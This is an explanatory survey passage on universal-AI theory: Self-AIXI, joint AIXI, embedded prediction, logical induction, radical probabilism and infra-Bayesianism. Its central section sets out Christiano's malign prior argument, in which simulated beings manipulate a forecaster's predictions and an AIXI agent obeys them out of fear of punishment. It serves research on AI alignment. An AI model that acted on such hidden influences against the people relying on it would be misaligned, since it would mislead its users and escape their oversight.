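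Wyeth and colleagues suggest that Self-AIXI may resemble human planning, since people make plans without knowing whether they will stick to them. Someone who expects to give up on a diet in a week may sensibly decide not to buy the expensive ingredients. Many game-playing programs save time by learning to predict the moves a long search would recommend, and Self-AIXI goes further by replacing the search entirely.

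Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's, but they assumed that the agent's own policy is in its class of policies, without constructing a class that contains it. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct one. They don't address a further assumption, roughly that the agent behaves reasonably in situations its own policy wouldn't lead to. They say nobody has shown that this assumption holds for any choice of classes.

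*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes to avoid these assumptions by having Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ each turn. The agent in the example would then sometimes enter the room, press the right button, and learn to expect this of itself. The paper proves that this version comes close to optimal in the long run, and how close depends on $\varepsilon$. However, like other agents that never stop exploring, it sooner or later steps into any trap within reach.

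Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing from its own choice about what a copy of itself will choose. Orseau and Ring had already removed this separation in 2012, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a string of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. The environment runs the string and can overwrite it. The best agent of a given size is the string that leads to the highest expected utility if a designer places it in the world at the start.

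This definition covers the cases that defeat a Cartesian agent. A string that drops an anvil on its own hardware scores badly because of what happens next, so it doesn't need a concept of death. In Soares's Botworld game, the best string would be a program like the one he wrote by hand, which changes its own registers to suit Omega. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Their objection is fair, because Orseau and Ring's definition only ranks strings by their results, while AIXI's formula specifies what an agent should do with each new percept. The designer still judges strings by expected utility, but the winning string may not have beliefs or make plans.

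### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter's proposal, which they call joint AIXI, stays much closer to AIXI than either Orseau and Ring's model or infra-Bayesianism, which gives up the single prior. Joint AIXI uses the Solomonoff prior to predict actions and percepts as a single sequence, so a program has to predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. This is the most obvious way to put AIXI inside its own model, and other researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

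Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the programs that predicted that action and less to the others. Suppose the agent knows that it and its copy run the same program, and thinks that program is equally likely to cooperate or defect. With the same payoffs as before, AIXI gives the copy a 50% chance of cooperating whichever move it makes itself, so it values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3. Joint AIXI infers that the copy will make the same move it does, so it values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1.

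The drawback appears in a simple environment where each percept copies the action before it, so an agent that presses 1 then sees 1. AIXI learns this quickly because its programs receive the actions as input. For the same reason, it can learn that a copy's moves match its own.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's prior can fail to learn the rule. They adapt a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability the prior gives the correct percept keeps dropping below a fixed level less than 1, however long the game goes on. A person would notice the rule after a few presses, since they wouldn't need to predict their own presses.

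The failure occurs because a program must now predict the actions as well. A program that copies correctly but treats the actions as coin flips loses half its weight each turn. Another program may fit the actions better and then stop before writing the next percept. Someone who knows the prior can choose actions that repeatedly give programs of this second kind more relative weight. The theorem requires such an adversary, and the sequence of actions must be incomputable, because Solomonoff's ordinary convergence theorem applies to computable sequences.

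The positive result is for a normalised prior, which divides the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their sum so that they add up to one. With it, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, even if an adversary chooses the actions. The original prior's error therefore lies in the probability it gives to the sequence ending, rather than in expecting the opposite percept. For example, it might give 70% to the correct percept, 0.1% to the wrong one, and the rest to the sequence ending. Normalising raises the 70% to about 99.9%. If the missing probability is read as the probability of death, the unnormalised agent continues to expect that its next press may kill it, while AIXI expects this less and less as it survives.

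Neither theorem establishes how joint AIXI would behave. The convergence theorem doesn't cover its actions, because they come from its own policy, which is incomputable. But nobody has shown that this policy would produce one of the harmful sequences. It is also unknown whether the normalised version can learn environments that involve chance, as AIXI is guaranteed to do. Wyeth and Hutter think this unlikely against an adversary. Their theorem also lacks AIXI's guarantee about how long learning takes.

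Wyeth and Hutter briefly mention a compromise, a mixture of programs that predict both actions and percepts but whose weights change only according to how well they predict percepts. They show that, whatever the actions, this mixture gives any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's prior gives it, so it can't fail on the copying rule. The mixture can still include programs that treat an action as evidence about the world. They don't analyse how an agent with this mixture would act.

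### Agents that resemble each other

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), by a team at Google that includes Hutter, also has agents predict their actions and percepts together. Each hypothesis is a "universe", which contains the agent, its environment and any other agents. The agents condition on their own actions, as in evidential decision theory. The first part of the paper assumes a grain of truth, that is, that the real universe is in each agent's hypothesis class. The second part constructs agents for which this holds, using a Solomonoff prior over a class that includes all computable universes. The construction relies on reflective oracles, so it too raises the question of which oracle to use.

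These agents' prior favors universes in which other agents are like them. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent's program. Describing two unrelated agents then takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes about 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use the program twice. The universe with copies therefore starts with far more weight. The opposite is true for AIXI, because its programs don't contain AIXI and so can't reuse its description for the copy.

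The paper proves that a Solomonoff prior over universes always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment to some degree. Cooperation in a single-round dilemma requires more than that. Let $m$ be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth $3m$ and defecting is worth $m+5(1-m)$, so the agent should cooperate if

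$$m>\frac{5}{7}\approx 71\%.$$

An exact copy meets this condition easily, and a stranger with a vaguely similar design may not.

The framework replaces the Nash equilibrium with two concepts. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response given how similar the agents actually are. Two identical agents can cooperate in such an equilibrium because neither can expect to defect alone. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each policy only has to be the best response given the agent's own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to those of other agents.

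The convergence theorem covers only subjective embedded equilibria. Agents with a grain of truth end up close to one, but their beliefs about actions they never take may stay wrong. Two copies of an agent could defect in every round, each convinced that the other would defect regardless of its own choice, and never see evidence against this. The framework therefore shows that cooperation between similar agents can be rational without reading each other's code, which LaVictoire and colleagues' programs need to do, but it doesn't guarantee that similar agents will cooperate.

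People also treat their own choices as evidence about others. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising sign. Those who agreed estimated that about 62% of other students would agree too, and those who refused estimated that about 67% would refuse. Ross and colleagues called this a false consensus, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be sound reasoning. Someone who starts out thinking every rate of agreement equally likely, and then sees one person agree, should expect two-thirds of others to agree, even if that person is themselves. But two-thirds is less than 5/7, so in the dilemma above a selfish player with no other evidence about a stranger should still defect.

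## 2016 to 2025: the argument that the Solomonoff prior can be manipulated

Some programs in AIXI's hypothesis class simulate whole universes, including the intelligent beings who evolve in them, although none simulates a second AIXI. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that some of these beings would try to influence the forecasts of people who use the Solomonoff prior, and that they might succeed. His claim, which became known as the malign prior argument, is about the prior itself, so it applies to a system that only makes forecasts as well as to AIXI.

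### How simulated beings could influence a forecast

The argument has five steps.

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. The Solomonoff prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so these programs have a lot of weight.
2. Intelligent life evolves in some of these universes and gradually takes control of its surroundings.
3. One such civilisation discovers that a short program could generate its universe. It also works out that people elsewhere make important decisions using the Solomonoff prior.
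4. It simulates those people to find out what data their forecaster receives. It then writes the same data in the places from which a short program would be likely to read its output.
5. When the people are about to rely on a forecast, it writes something else, which it has chosen to influence their decision.

The first step is the least doubtful. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, can be written in a few dozen characters in some programming languages, and people have built working computers inside it. The second step is a guess about what such worlds produce if they are large enough and run for long enough. The third and fourth steps depend on a civilisation having a motive. Christiano suggests that it might care about what happens in other universes, and that trying to influence them would take only a tiny part of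 its resources.

The fifth step adds nothing to the program's length. A program that copied our physics until 2040 and then output false predictions would need extra bits to specify the date and the predictions. In Christiano's scenario, the simulated beings' decisions produce the false predictions, and the program already simulates those beings.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of a forecast worth manipulating. People feed a forecaster data from a sensor and ask what someone in a sealed room will have written after thinking for a year. They get the result of a year's thought without the wait, but if the simulators control the forecast, they receive the simulators' advice instead.

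The simulators could influence AIXI more directly. If AIXI assigns a high probability to being in their simulation, it expects them to control its reward, so it has a reason to do whatever it predicts they want.

### Adding up the description lengths

The simulators matter only if their program's weight is comparable to that of the direct program, which simulates our universe and copies the data from the real sensor. At first sight the simulators' program has too little weight, because they have to reproduce our universe, so their program must specify our universe as well as their own.

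However, the simulators' program can save bits in specifying which data to output. The laws of physics don't single out any sensor, so the direct program has to pick out this one from every possible source of data, including the insides of stars and dust clouds. The simulators copy only data that somebody is using for an important decision, so their program has far fewer sources to choose from. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) reduces the question to whether the laws of the simulators' universe take more bits to state than a pointer to our planet.

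The lengths in this table are invented to show how the sum works.

| What the program has to specify | Direct program | Simulators' program |
|---|---|---|
| Our universe | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| The simulators' universe | – | 60 bits |
| That they evolve and decide to do this | – | 20 bits |
| Where in their universe to read the output | – | 20 bits |
| Which sensor's data to output | 300 bits | 180 bits |
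| Total | 800 bits | 780 bits |

The simulators' program is 20 bits shorter, so it starts with about a million times the weight of the direct program. If their universe took 100 bits instead of 60, the direct program would start with about a million times the weight of theirs. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Wyeth isn't sure which program would be shorter.

A third kind of program could save the same number of bits without any simulators, by specifying directly that the sensor feeds an important forecast. If this condition takes $c$ bits to state, the program's length is $680+c$ bits, which is less than 780 if $c$ is below 100. Christiano thinks the condition would take more than that. The condition refers to the Solomonoff prior, and describing a computing language within itself usually takes far more bits than describing a simple universe where life evolves. This is one of the weakest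 points of the argument, because it compares two lengths that nobody has measured.

In Wei Dai's version, the two universes share the same laws and differ only in how they started. The simulators build a trillion physical copies of our world, with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. Dai reasoned that each copy would have about the same weight as the original, so the copies together would far outweigh it. Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one. Picking out one of a trillion copies takes about 40 bits, which divides its weight by about a trillion.

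### If the interference never comes

A forecaster that believes in the simulators expects them to interfere at some point, so every important moment that passes normally is evidence against their existence. Suppose they would interfere at each such moment with a probability of 10%. Each moment without interference then multiplies the odds that they exist by 0.9, and odds of a million to one in favour become even after about 130 moments.

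Wei Dai replied that the simulators can avoid this loss. Some time after they interfere with a simulation, they can stop it and use its computers to run a new one from the last moment before the interference. That way, there are always simulated forecasters whose record so far is entirely normal but who will face interference later.

Restarting slows the loss but doesn't stop it. As Wyeth points out, a full description of a simulated forecaster has to specify when the interference comes. The prior divides a fixed amount of weight among the possible moments, and each moment's share is lost once it passes without interference. If the $n$-th important moment has a share of $1/(n(n+1))$, then $1/(n+1)$ of the weight is left after $n$ uneventful moments. Simulators who start with odds of a million to one in their favor would then stay ahead for about a million moments instead of 130. But the forecaster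 would consider interference less and less likely at each new moment. After 1,000 uneventful moments, even a forecaster certain of being simulated would put the chance of interference at the next one at about 0.1%.

Wyeth adds that the moments worth interfering with should be easy to describe, and that such moments become rare over time. Only about two million moments can have a description of 20 bits or less, however long the forecaster runs. He concludes that the forecaster would eventually learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation, but that the possibility could influence it for many years first, especially around important decisions.

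Solomonoff's theorem also limits how many mistakes the simulators can cause. If the direct program is the true one and takes 800 bits, the forecaster's total squared error is at most about 277, which allows fewer than 280 confident mistakes over an infinite sequence. But one mistake could do serious harm if it leads to an irreversible decision. Christiano accepts that the problem is unimportant wherever people learn the truth after every important decision and have time to recover.

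### Whether the simulators could do it

The simulators can't observe which program they are part of. A program's rules for writing output need not affect anything inside the universe it simulates, so they can't tell where in their universe the program reads its output from, or whether a given signal counts as a 0 or a 1. Christiano grants that they would never get feedback, but answers that they could write the same data in many places at once, such as a huge number of cameras or the highest-energy events they can produce. Most attempts would fail, but the simulators only have to succeed more often than a program would happen to read the right camera on Earth.

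Simulators with different aims might push a forecast in opposite directions. They would cancel out only if their programs had similar weights, and a universe that takes ten bits fewer to specify than its nearest rival has about a thousand times the weight. Several civilisations might also agree on a common aim, though Wyeth doubts that they could reason about one another well enough, since none of them can compute the Solomonoff prior.

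The same limit raises a more basic problem, which the blogger nostalgebraist points out in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024). Beings inside a Turing machine can neither use an incomputable prior nor simulate anyone who does, so the argument requires that understanding the prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because some algorithms solve the same problem far more efficiently than others. Solomonoff proved a general bound on how well his predictor performs without being able to run it, but manipulating a particular forecast takes much more detailed knowledge than proving such a bound.

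Real forecasters can't compute the prior, so the argument matters in practice only if it applies to approximations. One commenter on Wyeth's post proposed considering only programs up to a fixed length and running time, which keeps a version of Solomonoff's error bound. Another objected that the time limit would probably exclude any full simulation of our universe, because it takes so much computation. The best remaining programs would be shortcuts, and one of them might be an efficient predictor with goals of its own. Such a predictor could be right nearly always and make its errors only when they matter, which an error bound on the whole sequence permits. The objector offered to pay perhaps $400 for a good explanation of why the bound rules this out.

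Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that two standard defences of the theory are in tension. One is that different versions of the prior come to agree as data accumulate, and the other is that computable approximations exist. So someone who relies on convergence to overcome the simulators' influence can't assume that a computable approximation will converge in the same way.

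### Why Wyeth changed his mind

In January 2025, Wyeth called the argument weak and complained that it had no mathematical proof, although LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 onwards. His main objection was that a Bayesian forecaster considers the simulators only to the extent that they might be producing its data. The argument therefore depends on the hypothesis that we live in a simulation, which lengthens the description of the world and seems to explain nothing. If the evidence did favour that hypothesis, the forecaster would be right to take it seriously, so nobody would be manipulating the forecaster.

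In April he withdrew this objection after conversations at a conference, above all with the researcher Sam Eisenstat. He had come to think that, under the Solomonoff prior, the simulators do help explain why the data come from a sensor attached to a computer that makes predictions. This would not surprise a person, because anything that reasons about our universe is part of it. Under the Solomonoff prior, however, it is a coincidence, and the direct program needs extra bits to specify it, as shown in the last row of the table above. The simulators' program needs fewer bits for this because it includes someone who chose the sensor for a reason.

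Wyeth compares this to an argument for the existence of God: it is unlikely that I would be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and cares about me. He used to believe Occam's razor would protect Solomonoff's forecaster from this kind of reasoning, but now believes the forecaster would take it more seriously than we do.

Wyeth still doubts that the simulators would succeed. Their universe must be simple, contain a great deal of computing power and produce life early, since a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. They must also care a great deal about universes they will never see, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. Our own universe must be computable, and the forecaster must be able to work out what the simulators want. Wyeth sees no obvious logical errors in the argument, but he guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign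 'in practice'".

He also considers it a needlessly complicated example of how a bad prior prevents exploration. This description fits an AIXI that obeys the simulators to avoid punishment. Wyeth notes that the agent would soon stop believing in a promised reward that never arrived, but a threat can stay credible for longer because the simulators would carry it out only if the agent disobeyed. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior works the same way. But their result requires someone to choose a hostile UTM, whereas Christiano's argument, if correct, applies to ordinary ones. It also applies to forecasters that take no actions and so have nothing to explore.

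### Why people don't obey simulators

People can understand the idea of living in a simulation without changing how they live. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations survive long enough to simulate their ancestors, almost none of those that survive want to, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. He thought the third claim had few radical consequences, because studying the world we see would still be the best way to learn how the simulators had set it up.

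People respond to unseen judges when they believe in them. Many religious believers, for example, follow demanding rules because they expect a god to reward or punish them. We therefore need to explain why simulators have so little influence on people.

People may have a better prior. They assume that they are thinkers who see the world through their own eyes, so they don't need simulators to explain why their data come from those eyes. If the direct program in the table also needed only 180 bits for the sensor, its total would be 680 bits, and it would outweigh the simulators' program by a factor of $2^{100}$. This explanation fits Wyeth's diagnosis best, though no experiment has tested it.

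Inattention probably also helps protect people. Most never work out what hypothetical simulators might want, and those who do tend to distrust long chains of speculation. A commenter on Wyeth's post expects the same rough common sense to protect early superintelligent machines. This protection is effective but fragile, because it depends on not following an argument to its end.

Another commenter suggested that the agent refuse on principle to do what the simulators want, since they would then have no reason to simulate it. The reply was that an agent has to base its choices on its beliefs. If those beliefs imply that disobedience leads to disaster, the agent can't set them aside, and it has no separate way of knowing that someone planted them.

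People refuse to pay blackmailers for reasons like the first commenter's, and functional decision theory would also recommend refusing here. Causal decision theory would not, because it treats the simulation's existence as already settled. Refusing works only against promises and threats. In the sealed-room example, the users receive a page of advice and nobody asks them to obey, so they have nothing to refuse.

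### Updating or the prior

Bayes' rule works correctly at every step of Christiano's argument. Conditioning adds weight to the simulators' program only for predicting the data, and reduces that weight if the interference never comes. The problem is in the starting weights, which are lower for the direct program because it has to specify the position of its sensor. A prior built on the expectation that its user is part of the world would remove most of the simulators' advantage. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, developed by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, tries to do this by describing the world without singling out a sensor.

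One commenter on Wyeth's post fears that any fixed prior would have a similar weakness, because some civilisation could exploit whichever universes the prior overrates. Wyeth replies that the obstacles he lists would also hinder simulators trying to exploit other priors. Neither offers a proof.

The comparison with people does count against Bayesian updating in one respect. Christiano and his critics examined the Solomonoff prior, found a consequence they thought unreasonable, and began to look for a better prior. Wei Dai observes in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that a Bayesian agent built around a universal prior could not realize that its prior is wrong. Conditioning changes the weights of hypotheses in response to data, but it has no step in which the agent judges the original weights to be mistaken. A designer could give the agent a mixture of several priors, but that mixture is itself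 a prior that the agent could not question.

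## 1954 to 2025: when the truth lies outside every hypothesis

Enough evidence can overcome a poor prior as long as the true hypothesis starts with some weight. AIXI gives weight to every computable environment, which it can do only because it has unlimited computation. People, and any machines they could build, are smaller than the world around them, so they cannot store an exact model of it or work out everything that follows from the models they do store. Standard Bayesian theory assumes an agent can do both.

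### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage laid the foundations of Bayesian decision theory, and he saw that the truth might lie outside every hypothesis an agent considers. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms behaves as if they assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and maximised expected utility. The proof assumes that the person starts with a complete list of the states the world might be in, and knows what each action would lead to in each state.

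Savage compared this to the proverb "look before you leap". Someone who followed it to the limit would make one decision in their life, choosing a plan for everything that could happen. AIXI does something close to this every turn. Savage thought nobody could plan a picnic or play chess that way, so he wanted people to apply the theory only to "small worlds", simplified descriptions that leave out most distinctions. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook's small world has two states, a good egg and a rotten one, and three actions: breaking the egg into the bowl, breaking it into a saucer to inspect it, and throwing it away.

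Savage had no rule for choosing a small world, and he doubted that anyone could state a complete one. A small world may leave out something that decides the outcome, and his axioms include no method for noticing the omission.

### Two coins and an alternating sequence

Suppose a forecaster watches a sequence of 0s and 1s and considers only two hypotheses, a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.7 and a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.3. The forecaster starts with even odds. The sequence actually alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

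| Turn | Probability of the 0.7 coin before the turn | Symbol | Probability the forecaster gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 |

After the first 1, the forecaster gives the 0.7 coin a probability of 0.7, so the chance it gives to a 0 is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The 0 then makes the odds even again, and the cycle repeats forever. On every second turn, the forecaster expects the last symbol to repeat and is wrong. It gives each pair of symbols a probability of 0.21, while assuming a fair coin would give 0.25.

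The forecaster applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their world, explains that the rule still limits how far the forecaster's total surprise can exceed that of its best hypothesis, or "expert". The limit depends on how much the forecaster trusted that expert at the start, and it is one bit for two equally trusted experts. The forecaster stays within the limit because each coin also gives every pair a probability of 0.21. It predicts about as well as its best expert, but both experts predict badly.

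A person would see the pattern within a few symbols, but looking for patterns makes people less accurate when there are none. If a coin shows 1 in 70% of tosses, always guessing 1 is right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess 1 in about 70% of turns, which is right only 58% of the time. In effect, they give up some accuracy in case the sequence isn't random. In 2008, Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler found that people who guessed this way were more likely to discover a pattern when the experimenters later introduced one.

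### Learning without the true hypothesis

Statisticians call a model misspecified if it doesn't include the process that generates the data. In 1966, Robert Berk showed that for independent observations, under mild conditions, a Bayesian's probability concentrates on the hypotheses that predict best on average. That is often good enough when a single hypothesis predicts best.

When two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the forecaster may never settle on one. Suppose the two-coin forecaster watches a fair coin. Each 1 multiplies the odds on the 0.7 coin by 7/3, and each 0 divides them by the same number. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of 1s and 0s typically differ by about 80, so the forecaster gives one of its coins odds of about $10^{29}$ to one. But as fair tosses continue, the lead switches between 1s and 0s infinitely often, so at some later time the forecaster will be just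 as certain of the other coin. *Embedded Agency* lists other problems that can arise when the true hypothesis is missing, including badly calibrated probabilities, bad estimates of averages and wrong conclusions about what causes what.

More data does not always help a Bayesian learner, even if one of its hypotheses predicts well. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed this in 2017 with simulated data in which some points were much noisier than others. Their learner wrongly assumed that the noise was equal everywhere. It spread its belief over needlessly complicated curves and predicted badly, although a simple curve available to it would have predicted well. They largely fixed the problem by making each observation count for less than it does under Bayes' rule.

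A missing hypothesis can also reduce the reward of an agent that acts. In 1991 the economist Yaw Nyarko showed that a seller with wrong theories of demand may switch back and forth between prices forever. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this happens.

| | Daily sales at a price of 2 | Daily sales at a price of 10 | Price that earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of strong demand | 34 | 10 | 10 |
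| Theory of weak demand | 27 | 3 | 2 |
| Truth | 34 | 2 | 2 |

A seller who believes demand is strong charges 10 and sells about 2 items a day, which fits weak demand better. The seller then switches to believing demand is weak, charges 2 and sells 34, which fits strong demand exactly, so the seller goes back to charging 10. If the random variation in sales follows the same bell curve at both prices, the seller ends up charging 10 on about 44% of days and takes in 47 a day on average, compared with 68 from charging 2 every day. A seller with no theory of demand who compared the takings at each price would soon stop charging 10.

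AIXI wouldn't make this mistake, because its class includes the true demand curve. But *Embedded Agency* points out that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume a realisable problem. If the world isn't computable, AIXI still predicts nearly as well as any computable forecaster, but nobody has proved that it acts well.

### Facts an agent could work out but hasn't

An agent may have the right hypothesis and still not know what it predicts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. The output might be unknown because the input depends on a coin toss that nobody saw, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and nobody has had time to work it out. Looking at the coin would resolve the first kind of uncertainty. The second kind is called logical uncertainty,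 and thought alone can remove it.

Probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about a digit that arithmetic already determines. Suppose the digit is a 7. That fact follows from arithmetic alone, so it also follows from 1 + 1 = 2. A statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the Bayesian must give 7 a probability of zero. A sensible person who hasn't done the calculation would give it 10%.

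AIXI has no logical uncertainty, because its formula uses the output of every program, including those that would run for longer than the age of the universe. For example, if AIXI knows that a screen will show a particular digit of π, it also knows the value of that digit.

An agent without this power has trouble even with ordinary evidence. Bayes' rule favours hypotheses that gave a higher probability to what happened, so an agent that can't work out those probabilities can't apply the rule. Scientists meet a related problem when a new theory explains an old observation. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the shift, and this counted strongly in the theory's favour, though nobody had observed anything new. A perfect Bayesian would have considered the theory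 and worked out its predictions before looking at Mercury.

*Embedded Agency* explains why putting a prior on mathematical statements and conditioning on each theorem as somebody proves it does not solve the problem. No computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a theory rich enough for arithmetic, so every hypothesis in such a prior is wrong about some statement. As proofs accumulate, the agent's beliefs can swing wildly, much as the two-coin forecaster's do when it watches a fair coin.

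Mathematicians judge unproven conjectures without a formal method. Nearly all of them believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because computers have confirmed it for an enormous range of numbers. This kind of reasoning sometimes goes wrong. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that among the whole numbers up to any limit above 1, at least half have an odd number of prime factors. The conjecture first fails at a limit of 906,150,257.

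### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues start from the Dutch book argument for the laws of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that only someone whose beliefs obey these laws is safe from such bets. But a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the agent can guarantee a win, so complete safety requires knowing all of mathematics. Logical induction requires safety only from bookmakers with limited time to think.

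The definition works as follows.

1. A slow process proves theorems and adds them to a list, day after day.
2. The reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 dollars for every mathematical statement. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price is the reasoner's probability.
3. Each trader is a program that decides every day which shares to buy and sell at those prices. Its running time on day $n$ can grow only as fast as some fixed power of $n$.
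4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay above some fixed floor while its possible gains have no ceiling. The calculation counts every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems proved so far.

The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it. For example, a reasoner that always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents would fail, because a trader could buy one share a day. Once the proof appeared, each new share would bring a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, and the trader would have risked only what it spent before then.

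Some statements are about prices, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader should buy this statement when it costs less than 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, so that there is always a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells. Reflective oracles avoid similar paradoxes by answering at random.

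The same smoothness lets Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one firm, limits each trader's budget, and searches for prices at which the firm can make almost no profit. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so none of them can.

A logical inductor can become confident in a statement long before it sees a proof. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers every input at once. "On input 5,000 the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but may take centuries to check. If a reasoner kept pricing such statements too low, a trader could profit from them repeatedly, so it must eventually price every new one close to a dollar. In the same way, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to "this digit of π is a 7" for digits that no fast method can predict. AIXItl needed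 roughly this ability in the hash-string game, where it couldn't trust a pattern without a proof. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds that logical inductors come to trust their own reasoning.

Logical induction requires an agent's beliefs to obey the laws of probability only in the limit, not at every moment. Its guarantees constrain those beliefs little on any particular day. If all of a logical inductor's probabilities on day 23 were changed to zero, it would still meet the definition. No algorithm can calculate in advance how long the reasoner will take to become confident of a given theorem, because that calculation would settle which statements have proofs. The method also gives no way to choose what to think about or how to act. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately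 impractical".

### Radical probabilism

A logical inductor revises its probabilities after further computation, without any new observation, and so breaks the Bayesian rule of updating only by conditioning. Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of agency, concluded that the rule was too narrow. In *Radical Probabilism*, he takes up and explains an older idea of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

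Conditioning assumes that an agent becomes completely certain of whatever it observes, that the observation doesn't change what the agent thinks would follow from it, and that beliefs change only in response to observations. Radical probabilism keeps probabilities but drops all three as general requirements.

Jeffrey's best-known example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. A shopkeeper initially thinks the cloth is equally likely to be green or blue, and that the chance of selling it is 40% if it is green and 90% if it is blue. After looking at it by candlelight, the shopkeeper thinks it is green with probability 0.8. The shopkeeper has not learned any statement for certain, so there is nothing to condition on. Jeffrey's rule keeps the old probabilities of a sale given each color and weights them by the new probabilities of the colors. The chance of a sale falls from 65% to 0.8 × 0.4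 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 50%.

In remarks published with a talk that Ben Pace transcribed, Demski finds an equivalent method, called virtual evidence, more practical. The shopkeeper says that the look favours green over blue by four to one, instead of stating a new probability. This also gives 80% here, but it makes several looks easier to combine. A second, independent look that favoured blue by two to one would leave the odds at two to one for green, whichever look came first. If each look instead set the probability of green directly, the last one would override the others.

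The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the standard rule demands a lot of an agent's senses, because the agent must update on a piece of evidence whenever it is true and never when it is false. AIXI meets this condition by definition, since its percepts are symbols on a tape that nothing else can alter, but a robot with a dirty camera or a damaged memory does not meet it.

An agent that may revise its beliefs by reflection can also decide that its prior was wrong, which the strictly Bayesian agent in the argument about simulators could not do. But the theory gives little guidance about what to believe next. The main remaining rule is that an agent shouldn't expect its probabilities to rise or fall on average. If it gives a claim 50% today and expects to give it 60% on average tomorrow, it should raise its probability now, or a bookmaker could buy its bets today and sell them back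 at a profit.

According to the traditional argument for conditioning, a bookmaker who knows an agent's updating rule can exploit any rule except conditioning. A radical probabilist can answer that it has no fixed rule for the bookmaker to know. This defense works only until a bookmaker with more computing power learns the agent's habits, so the agent's safety depends on how clever the bookmakers are, as in logical induction. Radical probabilism lets an agent adopt the missing hypothesis in the coin example but doesn't supply it. Demski asks in the talk how an agent can give weight to "I don't have a good hypothesis" when that statement makes no predictions.

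### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed hypotheses that don't have to predict everything. In their theory, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set. Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and others working on imprecise probability had already used such sets, which Levi called credal sets.

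Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on a colour or pair of colours pays $90 if it wins, so each winning ball adds a dollar to the bet's expected value. Let $b$ be the number of black balls.

| Bet | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 |
| Black | $b$ | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $90-b$ | 30 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 60 |

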